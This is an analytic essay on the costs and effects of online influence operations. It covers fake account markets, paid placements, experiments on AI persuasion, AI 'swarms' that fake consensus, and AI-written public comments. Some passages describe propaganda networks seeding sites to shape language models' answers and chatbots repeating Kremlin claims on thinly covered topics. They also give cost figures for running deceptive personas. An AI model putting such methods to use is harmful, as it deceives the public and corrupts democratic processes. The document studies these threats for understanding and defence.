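| Platform | Price of an account (euro cents) | Accounts removed | Price per surviving account (euro cents) | Fake engagement still online |
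|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 0.8 | 22% | 1.0 | 84% |
| X | 1.3 | 82% | 7.2 | 43% |
| YouTube | 6.7 | 55% | 15 | 56% |
| TikTok | 7.2 | 4% | 7.5 | 68% or 83% |
| Facebook | 8.6 | 39% | 14 | 79% |
| Bluesky | 11.6 | 55% | 26 | 100% |
| VKontakte | 71.5 | 96% | 1,790 | 70% |

Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues give both figures for TikTok. The price per surviving account is based on the assumption that the accounts on sale would be removed as often as those that delivered the engagement. This probably overstates the cost for a careful operator, because accounts that sell likes in bulk are easy to spot.

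Platforms removed 50.4 percent of the accounts on average, up from 13 percent in 2024. Fredheim, Bay and colleagues (2023), in *Social Media Manipulation 2022/2023*, argued that removals should raise the price of manipulation, because sellers have to replace accounts or rewrite their software and will pass on the cost. X fits this argument, since it removed 82 percent of the accounts and became the most expensive platform on which to buy a standard basket of engagement. But VKontakte removed 96 percent, and the price of its basket fell.

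The likely reason is that deleting VKontakte's fake accounts did not delete most of their engagement. The sellers had already delivered what the customer paid for, so losing an account cost them only the price of a replacement. Removal hurts an operator more when the platform removes the account before the operator has finished using it, or also deletes what the account produced. Delivery did slow in 2025, when sellers delivered about 76.5 percent of the orders within 72 hours, compared with 96 percent the year before.

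Political customers use the same sellers. Journalists in Bangladesh bought fake Facebook reactions and found many of the same profiles on the pages of dozens of political actors, including at least six candidates in the February 2026 election (The Star, *Fake ‘haha’ reactions attack political opponents ahead of Bangladesh elections*, 2026).

### Paying for a real audience

An operator with plenty of accounts may still have no readers. The Spamouflage accounts that Graphika studied posted an AI-generated video about President Trump on six platforms, including on 47 YouTube channels. It received almost no engagement except on Facebook, where 15 other accounts, probably fake, liked it or commented.

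Reaching real people costs much more than faking their attention. On X, €10 bought 156,000 fake views in 2025, or about 6 euro cents per thousand. The Social Design Agency paid Meta an average of $3.22 per thousand for advertisements that real users saw, more than 40 times as much.

Bouchaud, Lesplingart and Atanasova (2025), in *Influence by Design*, calculated the $3.22 from 480 screenshots of the advertising software that the agency's staff used. The screenshots show at least 170 fake accounts buying advertisements. Between May and July 2022, these advertisements received 15.2 million views and 74,000 clicks for about $48,000, or 65 cents a click. Bouchaud and colleagues combined the prices with other records of the campaign's advertisements to estimate that Meta received at least $455,000 between mid-2022 and mid-2024, about $330,000 of it after the European Union had sanctioned the agency.

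The agency paid for advertising even though, by its own count, its bots posted millions of comments a month, which suggests that it did not regard the comments as a substitute for an audience. Cheaper writing would not have reduced the advertising bill much, because Meta charges each time it shows an advertisement.

The agency had problems with detection as well as money. In June 2024 its staff noted that Meta was blocking all their political advertisements in Germany, while "loopholes" remained in France, Italy and Poland. They began replacing letters with lookalike characters and using pictures of cats and celebrities to deliver their message more subtly. In Germany, detection had become the binding constraint, and a larger budget would not have helped.

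Others can still buy this kind of reach cheaply. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues used purchased fake accounts to run advertisements on five platforms and received 206,234 views for €130, or 63 euro cents per thousand views. TikTok and Facebook blocked nearly all the fake comments the researchers ordered for the advertisements, but on Instagram they received more than three times as many as they had paid for.

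Established news outlets are the most expensive way to reach an audience. *Propaganda Machine* (Peruchon and Layan, February 2026) reports on 76 leaked documents from a Russian network that calls itself the Company. Associates of Yevgeny Prigozhin used to run it, and Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service now supervises it. Between January and October 2024 the network spent about $750,000 a month on influence work in Africa, Latin America and the Middle East, often including more than $300,000 for placing articles.

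The Company paid journalists and outlets up to $600 for an article in Benin, $2,500 in Argentina and $10,000 for one about Libya. Ephrem Yalike, a journalist in the Central African Republic, earned $50 an article, and three articles paid more than his usual monthly salary. A writer could produce the text for far less than the larger fees, so most of that money must have paid for the outlet's name and its readers' trust.

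If articles took $300,000 of the $750,000, other costs made up 60 percent. Even if AI eliminated those costs, including the salaries of nearly 90 political consultants, the labor-cap formula would give only 2.5 times as many articles. In practice the gain would be smaller, because some of those consultants cultivate the editors who accept the money.

The files do not show whether the articles achieved anything. The people who wrote the files praise their own successes, take credit for other organizations' work and leave out their failures. The budget does show what the network thought was worth buying.

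### Whether AI makes these costs fall too

AI can do much of the work of running an account. In 2025 tests, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues wrote software that opened accounts automatically on TikTok, Instagram, X and YouTube. They also built a system that turned a spreadsheet of prompts into text, pictures and videos and posted them on all seven platforms without further human work.

AI does not make SIM cards cheaper, and can raise their price by increasing demand. Facebook and Bluesky also immediately suspended the automatically opened accounts, so cheap software did not remove the need for accounts that look as if people opened them.

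AI may reduce the cost of reach by finding existing audiences. Cyabra, a company that detects fake accounts, compared bots from 2018 to 2023 with bots from 2024 and 2025 for the NATO center. The older bots mostly posted on their own pages and interacted with one another. The newer ones use AI to find popular posts by journalists and influencers and reply in the language and tone of the conversation, which lets them reach those audiences for free. Cyabra classified 22 percent of 3,622 profiles discussing Russian drones over Poland in September 2025 as fake, though the company sells this kind of detection and the sample covers one event.

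An operator could also replace a paid article with an invented news site, as LKM did. That saves the fee, but the site starts with no readers and no reputation.

Detection has also improved, but AI weakens any method that looks for repeated text. Operators do not always take advantage of this. In the second quarter of 2025, X removed 73 percent of the posts that analysts had found from one Russian campaign, and TikTok and Bluesky removed more than 90 percent, according to the Odessa Journal, which cites the Institute for Strategic Dialogue. The analysts thought the posts had become predictable enough for automated systems to recognize.

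Platforms can still judge accounts by their behavior instead of their wording, but they risk removing many real users by mistake. Suppose a platform has 100 million real accounts and one million fake ones, and its software catches 90 percent of the fakes while wrongly flagging 1 percent of real users. It would remove 900,000 fake accounts and one million real ones. The operator could replace the fakes for $90,000 at 10 cents each, but the platform would have lost a million customers. Cheaper computing does not solve this unless it also makes the software more accurate.

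Platforms also don't use all of their ability to detect fake activity. After Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues sent TikTok a sample of the manipulated posts, it removed the fake activity from those posts but left it on the others. TikTok could evidently recognize the activity, so detection may depend as much on how hard a platform looks as on its technology.

### Which cost binds now

The answer differs among a crude flood of comments, a network of credible personas and a campaign of planted news stories.

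An operator posting ten million comments from accounts that each last for 20 comments would need 500,000 accounts. At 10 cents each, the accounts would cost $50,000, while a model could write the comments for $6,000 without human review. Accounts would then make up 89 percent of the bill, close to the share attributed to writers in the strongest versions of the labor-cap argument. But the total of $56,000 is about an eightieth of what human writers would have charged, so the cost of accounts would limit volume at a far higher level than the cost of writers did.

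The ceiling depends heavily on the price of an account and how long it lasts. At the Japanese price of $4.93, the accounts would cost almost $2.5 million, which restores more than half of the old writing cost. At 10 cents each, they would cost less than human writing even if each account lasted for only one post. Removing accounts quickly therefore does little to limit floods if replacements stay this cheap.

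For an operation that uses credible personas, the price of accounts hardly matters. A thousand older Facebook accounts at $1.85 each would cost $1,850. If each posted twice a day, they would produce 60,000 posts a month, which would cost $26,400 if people wrote them and about $8,000 if a model wrote them and people reviewed them. AI removes most of the writing cost, but the operator can't spend the saving on more posts from the same accounts without making them look less human. The accounts that Two Six Technologies followed posted less as AI improved.

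Buying more accounts also adds risk because accounts from one supplier can expose one another. Graphika found a Bangladeshi seller because three of the 23 Spamouflage accounts on Facebook still displayed its logo. Detection is probably the binding constraint on this kind of network, since it limits how often each persona can post and how many personas an operator can run without revealing that they are connected.

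The main limit on planted stories is the number of outlets willing to publish them and the fees those outlets charge. A model could have written a thousand articles for the Company for a few dollars, but placing them at the top rate in Benin would still have cost $600,000. If articles cost less to write, placement fees could rise, because more clients would compete for the same outlets.

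## Whether more messages bring more influence

Cheaper writing matters to the public only if the extra messages change what people think, discuss or dare to say. Premise 5 assumes they do. Linvill and Warren (2023) point out in *Paths to Influence* that troll farms choose tactics to suit their goals. Extra messages likewise help more with some goals than with others.

| Goal | What an extra message has to do | When it adds nothing |
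|---|---|---|
| Persuade individuals | Reach someone new, or move a person further than earlier messages did | It reaches the same readers again, or readers who already agree |
| Fake a consensus | Look like one more independent person | Readers stop after a few voices, or notice that the voices are alike |
| Set the topic | Get real people to discuss the subject or look it up | Only the operator's own accounts take it up |
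| Drown out other speech | Use up space or time that real speakers need | A filter removes it, or a feed ranks it too low for anyone to see |

### Who received the Agency's tweets

The Internet Research Agency tried to persuade Americans during the 2016 election. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) measured the results in a survey of 1,496 people. The polling firm YouGov asked them about policy issues and the candidates in April 2016 and again just before the election, then asked afterwards how they had voted. The respondents also shared their Twitter account names, and the researchers collected the 1.2 billion posts sent over eight months by the accounts the respondents followed. They searched these for posts from accounts that Twitter had identified as Russian.

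About 63 percent of respondents had at least one Russian post in their feeds, which implies that some 32 million American Twitter users did. But 1 percent of respondents accounted for 70 percent of the exposures, and 10 percent accounted for 98 percent. In the last month of the campaign, the average feed contained about four Russian posts a day. If those posts were as concentrated as the rest, the most exposed 1 percent, about 15 respondents, averaged roughly 280 a day each, while the least exposed 90 percent averaged one every eleven days.

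The users who received the most Russian posts were also poor targets for persuasion. Strong Republicans, most of whom probably supported Donald Trump already, received about nine times as many as Democrats or independents.

Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between the Russian posts in people's feeds and changes in their opinions, their vote or how far apart they thought the candidates were. They estimated that the posts changed Trump's vote by −0.18 percentage points, with a 90 percent interval from −1.15 to 0.78. For 17 of 18 measures of opinion and polarization, they could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations, which social scientists usually consider small.

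The study could have missed a small effect on the vote. Half a percentage point lies well inside the interval, and Trump won Wisconsin by 0.77 points, although Hillary Clinton would have needed to win other states as well. The researchers also knew only which posts had appeared in a respondent's feed, not which ones the respondent read. Exposure to the posts was not random, and almost all of them went to a small, mostly Republican group, so the results are a poor guide to how the same posts would have affected undecided voters.

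Comparing people who received the posts with people who did not also misses any effect that reached both groups. If a reporter repeated a Russian claim on the evening news, people in both groups would have heard it. Eady and colleagues add that the campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had succeeded.

### Attention as the limit

The main objection to premise 5 is that content was never scarce. People already have far more to choose from than they can read. Respondents' feeds contained an average of 106 posts a day from national news media and 35 from politicians, compared with four from Russian accounts.

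If free labor had let the Agency post ten times as much, reaching the same people in the same proportions, the average feed would have contained 40 Russian posts a day, still well under half the number from news media. The 15 heaviest recipients would each have received 2,800 a day, far too many to read, and the bottom nine tenths would have received about one each.

Another part of the objection is that demand for propaganda is limited. People tend to follow accounts that suit their views, so propaganda mostly reaches those who already like its message. On this view, an operator with unlimited text would soon run out of people who wanted it.

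Demand explains the concentration well, but volume can still matter. By election day, 75 to 80 percent of the exposures came through retweets by ordinary accounts, so many recipients had not chosen to follow a Russian account. One percent of the Russian accounts produced 89 percent of the posts that reached respondents' feeds. The Agency might have saved most of its effort by running only those accounts, but it could not have known in advance which would succeed. Cheap writing would let an operator try many more personas, keep the few that attract followers and abandon the rest.

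### Persuasion by conversation

Experiments with AI-written messages show larger effects than Eady and colleagues found, partly because participants have agreed to pay attention. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed politics with one of 19 language models. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation.

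In one comparison, a 200-word message written by GPT-4o moved opinion by about 7 points, and a conversation with the same model moved it by about 10. A month later, between 36 and 42 percent of the conversation's effect remained. Instructing the model to supply facts and evidence worked better than instructing it to tell stories or appeal to the listener's morals. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

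A small open model that could run on a laptop became about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o when a second model chose its most persuasive replies. An operator could therefore get much of this persuasive effect without an AI company monitoring how the model is used. For single messages, further increases in model size add less and less persuasiveness, according to *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, an experiment with 25,982 American adults and 24 models.

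Not every experiment shows an advantage for conversation. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that in the United States neither interactive nor tailored messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Effects are also much smaller in the field. Eady and colleagues cite a large field experiment in which issue advertisements moved opinion by about 0.01 standard deviations. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 30, that would be about 0.3 points.

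Labor cost limited operators most in conversations, because each one reaches a single person. At Musser's average troll-farm wage of $5.47 an hour, a 14-minute conversation costs $1.28. A 44-cent post that 1,000 people read costs less than a twentieth of a cent per reader, so the conversation costs almost 3,000 times as much per person. Talking to several people at once wouldn't save much. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that skilled debaters took about 95 seconds to write each reply. Six replies take nine and a half minutes of a 14-minute conversation, so an employee could hold at most one and a half such conversations at once.

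The experiments covered 18,978 conversations and compared AI with people who had good reason to try hard. These people included winners of a persuasion tournament and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and prepared for about eight hours each.

| Persuader | Hourly pay | Wages for 14 minutes | Change in opinion, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | £12 | £2.80 | 4.7 |
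| Tournament winners | £24 | £5.60 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | £30 | £7.00 | 8.3 |
| AI | none | none | about 12.9 |

The wages exclude bonuses, which averaged £8 or more per conversation for the tournament winners and debaters. In a separate test, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations for Save the Children. A typical conversation has six AI replies of 294 words and uses about 11,000 tokens, including the model's rereading of the exchange before each reply. The computing would have cost 17 cents at Cohere's 2023 price, and costs about one cent at $1 per million tokens.

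AI was more persuasive because it supplied more information faster. When the researchers limited it to messages of about 50 words at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. Limiting its replies this way would therefore remove its extra persuasiveness but not its cost advantage, since a model could still hold thousands of slow conversations at once.

Whether operators can use this advantage depends on how they find people to talk to. The Social Design Agency paid Meta 65 cents a click. If one click in ten led to a full conversation, recruiting each participant would cost $6.50, and the employee's $1.28 would be 16 percent of the total. Free labor would then buy about 20 percent more conversations. But an agent that joins a discussion already under way, or inherits a real activist's contacts as the Iranian exile network's agent did, pays almost nothing to recruit.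 Labor is then nearly the whole cost, and removing it could allow many times more conversations. Earlier campaigns faced the same difficulty with tailored messages, which *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* attributes to the burden of profiling people and writing to each of them.

People are somewhat less persuaded by a model they suspect of bias. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. Telling participants that the model was biased against their party reduced its success in correcting them by 28 percent. A covert operator would not reveal that people were talking to a machine.

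### A chorus of invented voices

Faking a consensus takes few messages in any one place. If readers look at only the first ten comments under an article, six fake ones among them are enough to create an apparent majority, and another thousand would go unread. An operator gains from volume only by covering more articles. Six comments under each of 10,000 articles would cost $26,400 at Musser's 44 cents each, or $36 from a model with no human review. The comments must also seem to come from different people, which is hard for simple bots but easy for language models.

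Influence operations can also fake support without writing messages. In *Full Spectrum Propaganda Explained*, from Georgetown's McCourt School, DiResta explains that fake likes and shares make users think more people hold a position than really do.

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, argue that AI agents could do this on a much larger scale. They define a swarm as a set of agents that keep lasting identities, coordinate toward a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to people's responses, and work across platforms with little supervision. Such agents could join many separate communities and express the same opinion in each community's style. People often judge an opinion partly by how many others hold it, and they assume those others judged it independently. One operator running a thousand personas would therefore make one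 judgment look like a thousand. Schroeder and colleagues call the result synthetic consensus.

Evidence supports several parts of this argument. Wack and colleagues found that AI doubled a propaganda site's output without making it less credible. Models have shifted people's beliefs in laboratory experiments, and AI-generated fakes appeared in elections in four countries in 2024. Reports by the *New York Times* and Anthropic on largely automated campaigns suggest that the technical forecast has also begun to come true since the article appeared in January 2026.

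The effects on society are still forecasts. They include a lasting change in community norms, a collapse of trust that drives people into private groups, and doubts about elections that make emergency rule acceptable. Schroeder and colleagues call these pathways "conditional claims" that depend on whether platforms reward coordinated messaging. They note that people may turn to smaller communities and verified news outlets, which would reduce some of the harm.

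Schroeder and colleagues interpret the 2016 result differently from the skeptics. They cite the study by Eady and colleagues to illustrate how cost and speed limit operations that people run by hand, and say AI can help overcome these limits. But most users received very few of the Agency's tweets, and the bulk went to a small group of mostly committed partisans. More tweets from the same accounts would not have fixed that concentration. An AI swarm that found undecided people and joined their conversations might have, but nobody has measured whether a swarm can do this undetected.

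### One invented story a week

Changing what people talk about may require much less than changing their minds. Warren, Linvill and Saucier (2026), in *State-sponsored agenda setting*, studied 11 stories that Storm-1516 invented between July 2023 and December 2024. All claimed that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, or his wife had bought luxuries, including yachts, a vineyard and a Bugatti sports car. Nobody had previously associated Zelenskyy with most of these things, so the researchers could follow each story using words such as "Bugatti".

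For each story, the researchers calculated the share of posts on X mentioning Zelenskyy that also contained the story's keywords. They did so for the four weeks before its release, the week of release and the four weeks after, and made a similar calculation for Google searches. With 11 stories and nine weeks each, they had 99 observations for each measure. They fitted the equation

y = a + B₀W₀ + B₁W₁ + B₂W₂ + B₃W₃ + B₄W₄ + e.

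Here y is the share in a given week, a is the story's average share before release, and e is the unexplained remainder. Each W equals 1 in one particular week after release and 0 otherwise, so B₀ measures how much the share rose in the week of release.

To see whether the stories merely replaced other accusations, the researchers also used a language model to classify 40,000 posts about Zelenskyy by whether they implied he was corrupt.

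| Measure | Before release | Rise in week of release | Rise one week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts on X about the story | almost 0% | 7.6 points | about 1 point |
| Posts on X implying corruption | 10.2% | 6.8 points | none |
| Google searches about the story | 0.1% | 5.3 points | 2.5 points |

Accusations of corruption rose by nearly as much as discussion of the stories, so the stories mostly added to existing accusations. The effect faded within weeks. Over the whole 78 weeks, the 11 stories raised the share of posts alleging corruption by an average of about one percentage point, or roughly a tenth. Fact-checkers responded to nearly every story, often quickly, but posts rebutting the corruption claims made up only 0.3 percent of the conversation.

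Placement rather than volume seems to have caused the rise. The French government agency Viginum examined 77 Storm-1516 stories and found that the campaign sometimes published a story through individual fake accounts, then paid influencers with large followings to spread it. Viginum did not find widespread use of bot networks. When Warren and colleagues removed posts from the fifth of accounts with the fewest followers, which are most likely to be bots, the results were similar or stronger. People also searched for the stories on Google, which suggests real interest, although some may have been checking whether the stories were false.

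Posts on X about Zelenskyy averaged about 75,000 a day, so 7.6 percent of a typical week's posts would be about 40,000. Paying troll-farm employees 44 cents each to write that many would have cost about $17,500. Storm-1516 got people to write most of them for free. Linvill told Jackson and Hendrix that its influencers spread the stories in communities that want to believe them. Lack of demand, which limited the Agency's tweets, mattered less for Storm-1516 because it picked stories and messengers to suit an existing audience.

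The money paid for access to that audience. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026) reports that a single X account with more than 630,000 followers had published almost 60 of the stories. X banned the account after Bloomberg asked about it, then reinstated it a week later. Fees for influencers can be low. Warren and colleagues cite a CNN report about an American influencer who said a Russian agent paid him $100 to post a fake video about voter fraud.

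The 11 stories are about a sixth of the campaign's known output in that period, and investigators may have overlooked stories that failed to spread. Warren and colleagues could not rule out that some bots went undetected. Other news could also have raised interest in Zelenskyy's finances in some of the same weeks. They measured what people discussed and searched for, not what they believed or how they voted.

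The number of stories may matter to this campaign. Storm-1516 released about one a week, and each one renewed an effect that would otherwise have faded. If its other stories worked as well as these 11, the campaign accounted for roughly 7 to 10 percent of the discussion of its chosen topics throughout the period. AI could let it produce many more stories, but they would add to its influence only if the influencers and their followers stayed interested.

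Later counts suggest the campaign did release more. NewsGuard (2026), a company that rates the reliability of news sites, counted 34 false claims about France and Germany since January 2025, compared with 12 in the whole of 2024. The 34 claims received 274 million views on X, or about 8 million each. But those views are weak evidence of influence, because at the NATO center's price of €10 for 156,000 fake views, the same total would cost about €17,600.

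### Drowning out and filling gaps

Drowning out real speech depends on volume more than the other goals do, because the extra messages work by taking up space. King and colleagues recorded when Chinese officials posted in bursts, but not whether the posts distracted anyone. On platforms that rank posts, a flood must get past both the filters and the ranking to displace anything. A campaign aimed at one person is easier, because the target is likely to read the replies even if nobody else does. Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to harass politicians, journalists and dissidents in this way until some withdraw from public life. A government agency that has to process every public comment is also vulnerable to flooding.

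Fact-checkers are another such audience. Operation Overload, a Russian campaign that puts news outlets' logos on false videos, seems intended partly to waste fact-checkers' time, according to City Desk's *A Russian fake news ring was struggling. Then it targeted USAID* (2025). If each video took three hours to investigate, twenty a day would occupy seven or eight fact-checkers full time, unless they ignored the ones nobody was watching.

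Sending more messages also raises the chance that at least one succeeds. An analyst quoted by City Desk said that one video in 100 gaining attention would be a win for the campaign. If each video has an independent 1 percent chance, the probability of at least one success is 63 percent with 100 videos and 95 percent with 300. The probability would be lower for repetitive videos, since whatever makes one fail would probably make the others fail too.

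Some operators now write for AI systems rather than people. The pro-Kremlin Pravda network repeats articles across hundreds of sites with few human visitors, and Schroeder and colleagues say it appears designed to feed language models. This has had limited success with widely discussed falsehoods. In *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, Huo (2026) reports that popular chatbots mostly debunked false claims from China, Iran and Russia, and repeated them uncritically less often than search engines did. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse.

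Chatbots are much more vulnerable to propaganda when reliable coverage is missing. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (Global Disinformation Index, 2026) describes a test of Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on topics chosen because mainstream outlets had written little or nothing about them. Each model gave 128 answers, and about 70 percent repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites. That rate applies only to such topics, where an operator has few or no competing articles to outnumber and a handful of pages may be enough to influence the answers.

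## Public comments and letters, where effort counted as evidence

Most Americans on Twitter saw few or none of the Internet Research Agency's posts. A message to a government office is more likely to be read, because somebody there has to open it. American federal agencies must generally publish a proposed rule and accept comments from anyone before adopting it, and legislators employ staff to answer constituents. Premise 5, that more volume does more harm, is therefore more plausible for these messages than for tweets, and some of the harm doesn't require anyone to lie.

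### What a letter used to show

A letter to a town councillor is a costly signal, meaning it is informative because someone who did not mean it would not bother to write it. A resident writes only if being heard is worth the effort. If writing takes an evening, the councillor can infer that the resident cares more about the issue than about the evening. If a chatbot reduces the effort to almost nothing, the councillor learns only that the resident cares at least a little.

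Suppose a town plans to close its library and cut a bus route, and some residents object to each plan.

| Plan | Objectors who would give up an evening | Objectors who would give up only a minute | Letters if writing takes an evening | Letters if writing takes a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the library | 100 | 3,000 | 100 | 3,100 |
| Cut the bus route | 10 | 3,090 | 10 | 3,100 |

When writing a letter takes an evening, councillors can tell from the number of letters that ten times as many people feel strongly about the library as about the other issue. When it takes a minute, people who care only a little write too, and the two piles are the same size, although every letter is sincere. The larger piles do show how many people object at all, which the smaller ones did not, but a survey would measure that better.

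Job applications provide the best measurement of this loss. In *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan summarizes a study by Cui, Dias and Ye of 5 million cover letters on Freelancer.com. Using AI raised an applicant's chance of a callback by about half. But the correlation between callbacks and how closely a letter was tailored to the job fell by 51 percent. Employers turned to applicants' work history instead, but a councillor has no such record to check for people who write in.

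Some legislators already treat letters differently. One of them, Kevin McCabe, writes that two years ago representatives could respect the effort behind a letter even if they disagreed with it. Now a constituent can generate a 2,500-word rebuttal in thirty seconds, while a conscientious reply may take hours. McCabe still promises to answer people who write in their own words, but not what he calls "machine-generated political manifestos."

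Deception causes a different loss. The Administrative Conference of the United States, in *Adoption of Recommendations* (2021), advises federal agencies to handle falsely attributed comments, which carry the names of people who did not submit them, separately from comments that software wrote. If an agency finds and removes the falsely attributed comments, the rest are as informative as before. It has no such remedy when people use chatbots to write sincere letters, because there are no false letters to remove.

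### Twenty-two million comments

The largest known case of false attribution predates chatbots. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed repealing net neutrality, the rules that barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites. The agency received more than 22 million comments, and the New York Attorney General found that nearly 18 million were fake (Arbel 2021, Associated Press).

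An industry group called Broadband for America spent $4.2 million to generate more than 8.5 million of the fake comments, according to The Republic's *NY AG*. That is about 49 cents each, close to the 44-cent average for a troll farm's post. But the group was paying for names rather than writing. The campaign relied on lead generators, firms that collect people's contact details for marketers, which reused names and addresses they already had. Investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies had "direct knowledge of fraud," according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *N.Y. Attorney General* (2021).

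In a statement published with the Administrative Conference's advice, the law professor Richard Pierce says the industry spent $8.2 million on consultants. That would double the price to 96 cents per comment, though the larger sum may include work other than FCC comments.

On the other side, one college student in California used an automated script to submit about 7.7 million comments in favor of net neutrality, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*. If writing and running the script took 100 hours at $30 an hour, each comment cost 0.04 cents. That is less than a thousandth of what the industry paid per comment, and less than Musser's lowest estimate for AI text six years later. As with the Social Design Agency's bots, labor did not limit how many crude comments one person could send.

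The FCC repealed the rules, but the flood may not have changed the outcome, because the FCC had proposed the repeal before the comments arrived. According to Daily Journal, the industry campaign wanted to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover." It also produced about half a million fake letters to Congress. The clearest damage was to people trying to use the record. Randolph May, who had submitted comments in every net neutrality proceeding for fifteen years, wrote that the flood often overwhelmed the FCC's filing system and made it almost impossible to search for comments containing useful data.

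Until recently, people could inflate a comment count without writing anything. McKenzie (2026) reported that in July 2026 the official counter showed 496,769 comments on a proposed rule about federal research grants, of which just over 50,000 were public. *No, There Aren't 500,000 Comments on OMB's Proposed Reg* argues that the real total was probably close to the smaller number, because anyone could easily raise the counter on regulations.gov, the website that most federal agencies use. The opposition was still real, since about 94 percent of the published comments opposed the rule, according to Tech Policy Press.

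### Letters that legislators answered

In 2020, political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether machine-written letters could pass as constituents' mail. They had undergraduates write left-leaning and right-leaning letters on gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. Then they trained GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, on those letters and had it write more. They sent about 32,000 emails to more than 7,000 state legislators, half written by the students and half by GPT-3, according to The New Republic's *Here's What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians*.

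Legislators replied to the students' letters more often than to GPT-3's, but only by about 2 percentage points, and Brookings reports no difference on three of the six issues. The students' letters did better on policing, reproductive rights and taxes. Gothamist's *Politicians can’t tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents* reports that the two kinds did about equally well on guns and health, and that GPT-3's letters drew more replies on education.

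A sender whose letters cost nothing can make up for a 2-point gap in reply rates by sending a few more, and current models write far better than GPT-3. But a reply is weak evidence of influence, since an office may answer a letter politely and then ignore it. Legislators also had little reason in 2020 to suspect that a machine had written a letter, and many now have reason to.

The students' letters weren't evidence of conviction either, because the researchers had asked the students to argue both sides. Legislators couldn't tell, and answered these letters much as they answered the model's. Organizations that could afford writers have always been able to imitate conviction, and AI lets organizations that can't afford them do it too.

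### Campaigns that sell ease

In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution around Los Angeles, voted 7–5 against rules that would have added fees to gas furnaces and water heaters. An agenda item usually draws fewer than half a dozen comments, but before this vote the board had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules. The emails came through CiviClick, which advertises itself as an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform," according to *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, GovTech's reprint of a *Los Angeles Times* investigation.

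The district's security staff wrote to a small sample of the supposed senders. Of the five who replied, two confirmed that they had sent an email and three said they knew nothing about it. Even if those five were a random sample, the true share of false emails could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent. The district said it had too few replies to reach a conclusion.

Nobody outside the campaign knows what the AI did. CiviClick's chief executive said the company had contacted more than half a million people, which would mean that about 4 percent agreed to send something. If that is true, most of the emails represent real opinions. They are still weaker evidence of how strongly people felt than 20,000 letters once would have been, because the campaign's consultant, Matt Klink, hired the company partly "to make it easy" for people to contact the board.

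Agency insiders told the *Times* that the emails almost certainly influenced the vote, which would have gone the other way if two board members had switched sides. But almost 40 local governments and about 100 business and community groups also opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue. In February 2026, environmental groups asked the state attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate, according to CleanTechnica (2026).

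A much smaller number may have been enough farther north. The Bay Area's air regulator received at least 85 letters about a similar rule that seemed to come from worried residents. A software company that uses AI had sent them on behalf of the Bay Area Council, a business group, according to Green's *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (2026). The regulator's staff recommended delaying the rule by a year. One person writing a letter an hour could have produced all 85 in just over two weeks, so cheaper writing can't have mattered much. If the letters worked, it was because they appeared to come from 85 households. Ohio officials have also received seemingly fake comments opposing renewable energy, according to SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026).

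AI helps letter campaigns get around one older defense. Some agencies use software that groups identical comments, so staff can read a form letter once however many people send it. Legisletter, which sells AI-personalized letters, tells customers that agencies count 500 identical comments as one submission and that fewer than 50 personalized messages can move an undecided member of Congress. The company has a reason to exaggerate both claims. Still, readers used to take a form letter as a sign of mild interest and a personal one as a sign of strong interest, and software that personalizes every letter removes that distinction.

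### Whether numbers are supposed to matter

Pierce argues that federal agencies should never have counted comments. The Administrative Procedure Act requires them to consider the "relevant matter" in submissions, and courts require a response to any comment that raises a significant issue. Marcum and Paine, former officials who had to read such comments, agree in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (2026) that the law does not require agencies to weigh the volume. An argument backed by good data is equally useful whether an expert or a chatbot wrote it. On this view, fake comments are a nuisance, and agencies should tell the public plainly that a rulemaking is not a vote.

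That describes the law better than it describes practice. *Chapter 5 Conclusion*, from Devin Judge-Lord's research on pressure campaigns, reports that agencies are more likely to address concerns about fairness when more people raise them. Addressing a concern can mean only adding a paragraph to the published explanation. But companies probably would not have spent millions on net neutrality comments if they thought the number of comments didn't matter.

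Nina Mendelson, another law professor, argues that the number of comments should count in some rulemakings. The public may legally submit "views" as well as data, and a rule on public lands or accessible bathrooms depends partly on what people value. Mendelson would treat a large volume of comments as a "yellow flag," a reason for the agency to consult the affected community. She adds that the commenter's identity matters, since a wheelchair user's account of inaccessible bathrooms is evidence that nobody else can supply. A chatbot can invent such an account in seconds, so false attribution can corrupt the content of the record as well as the comment count.

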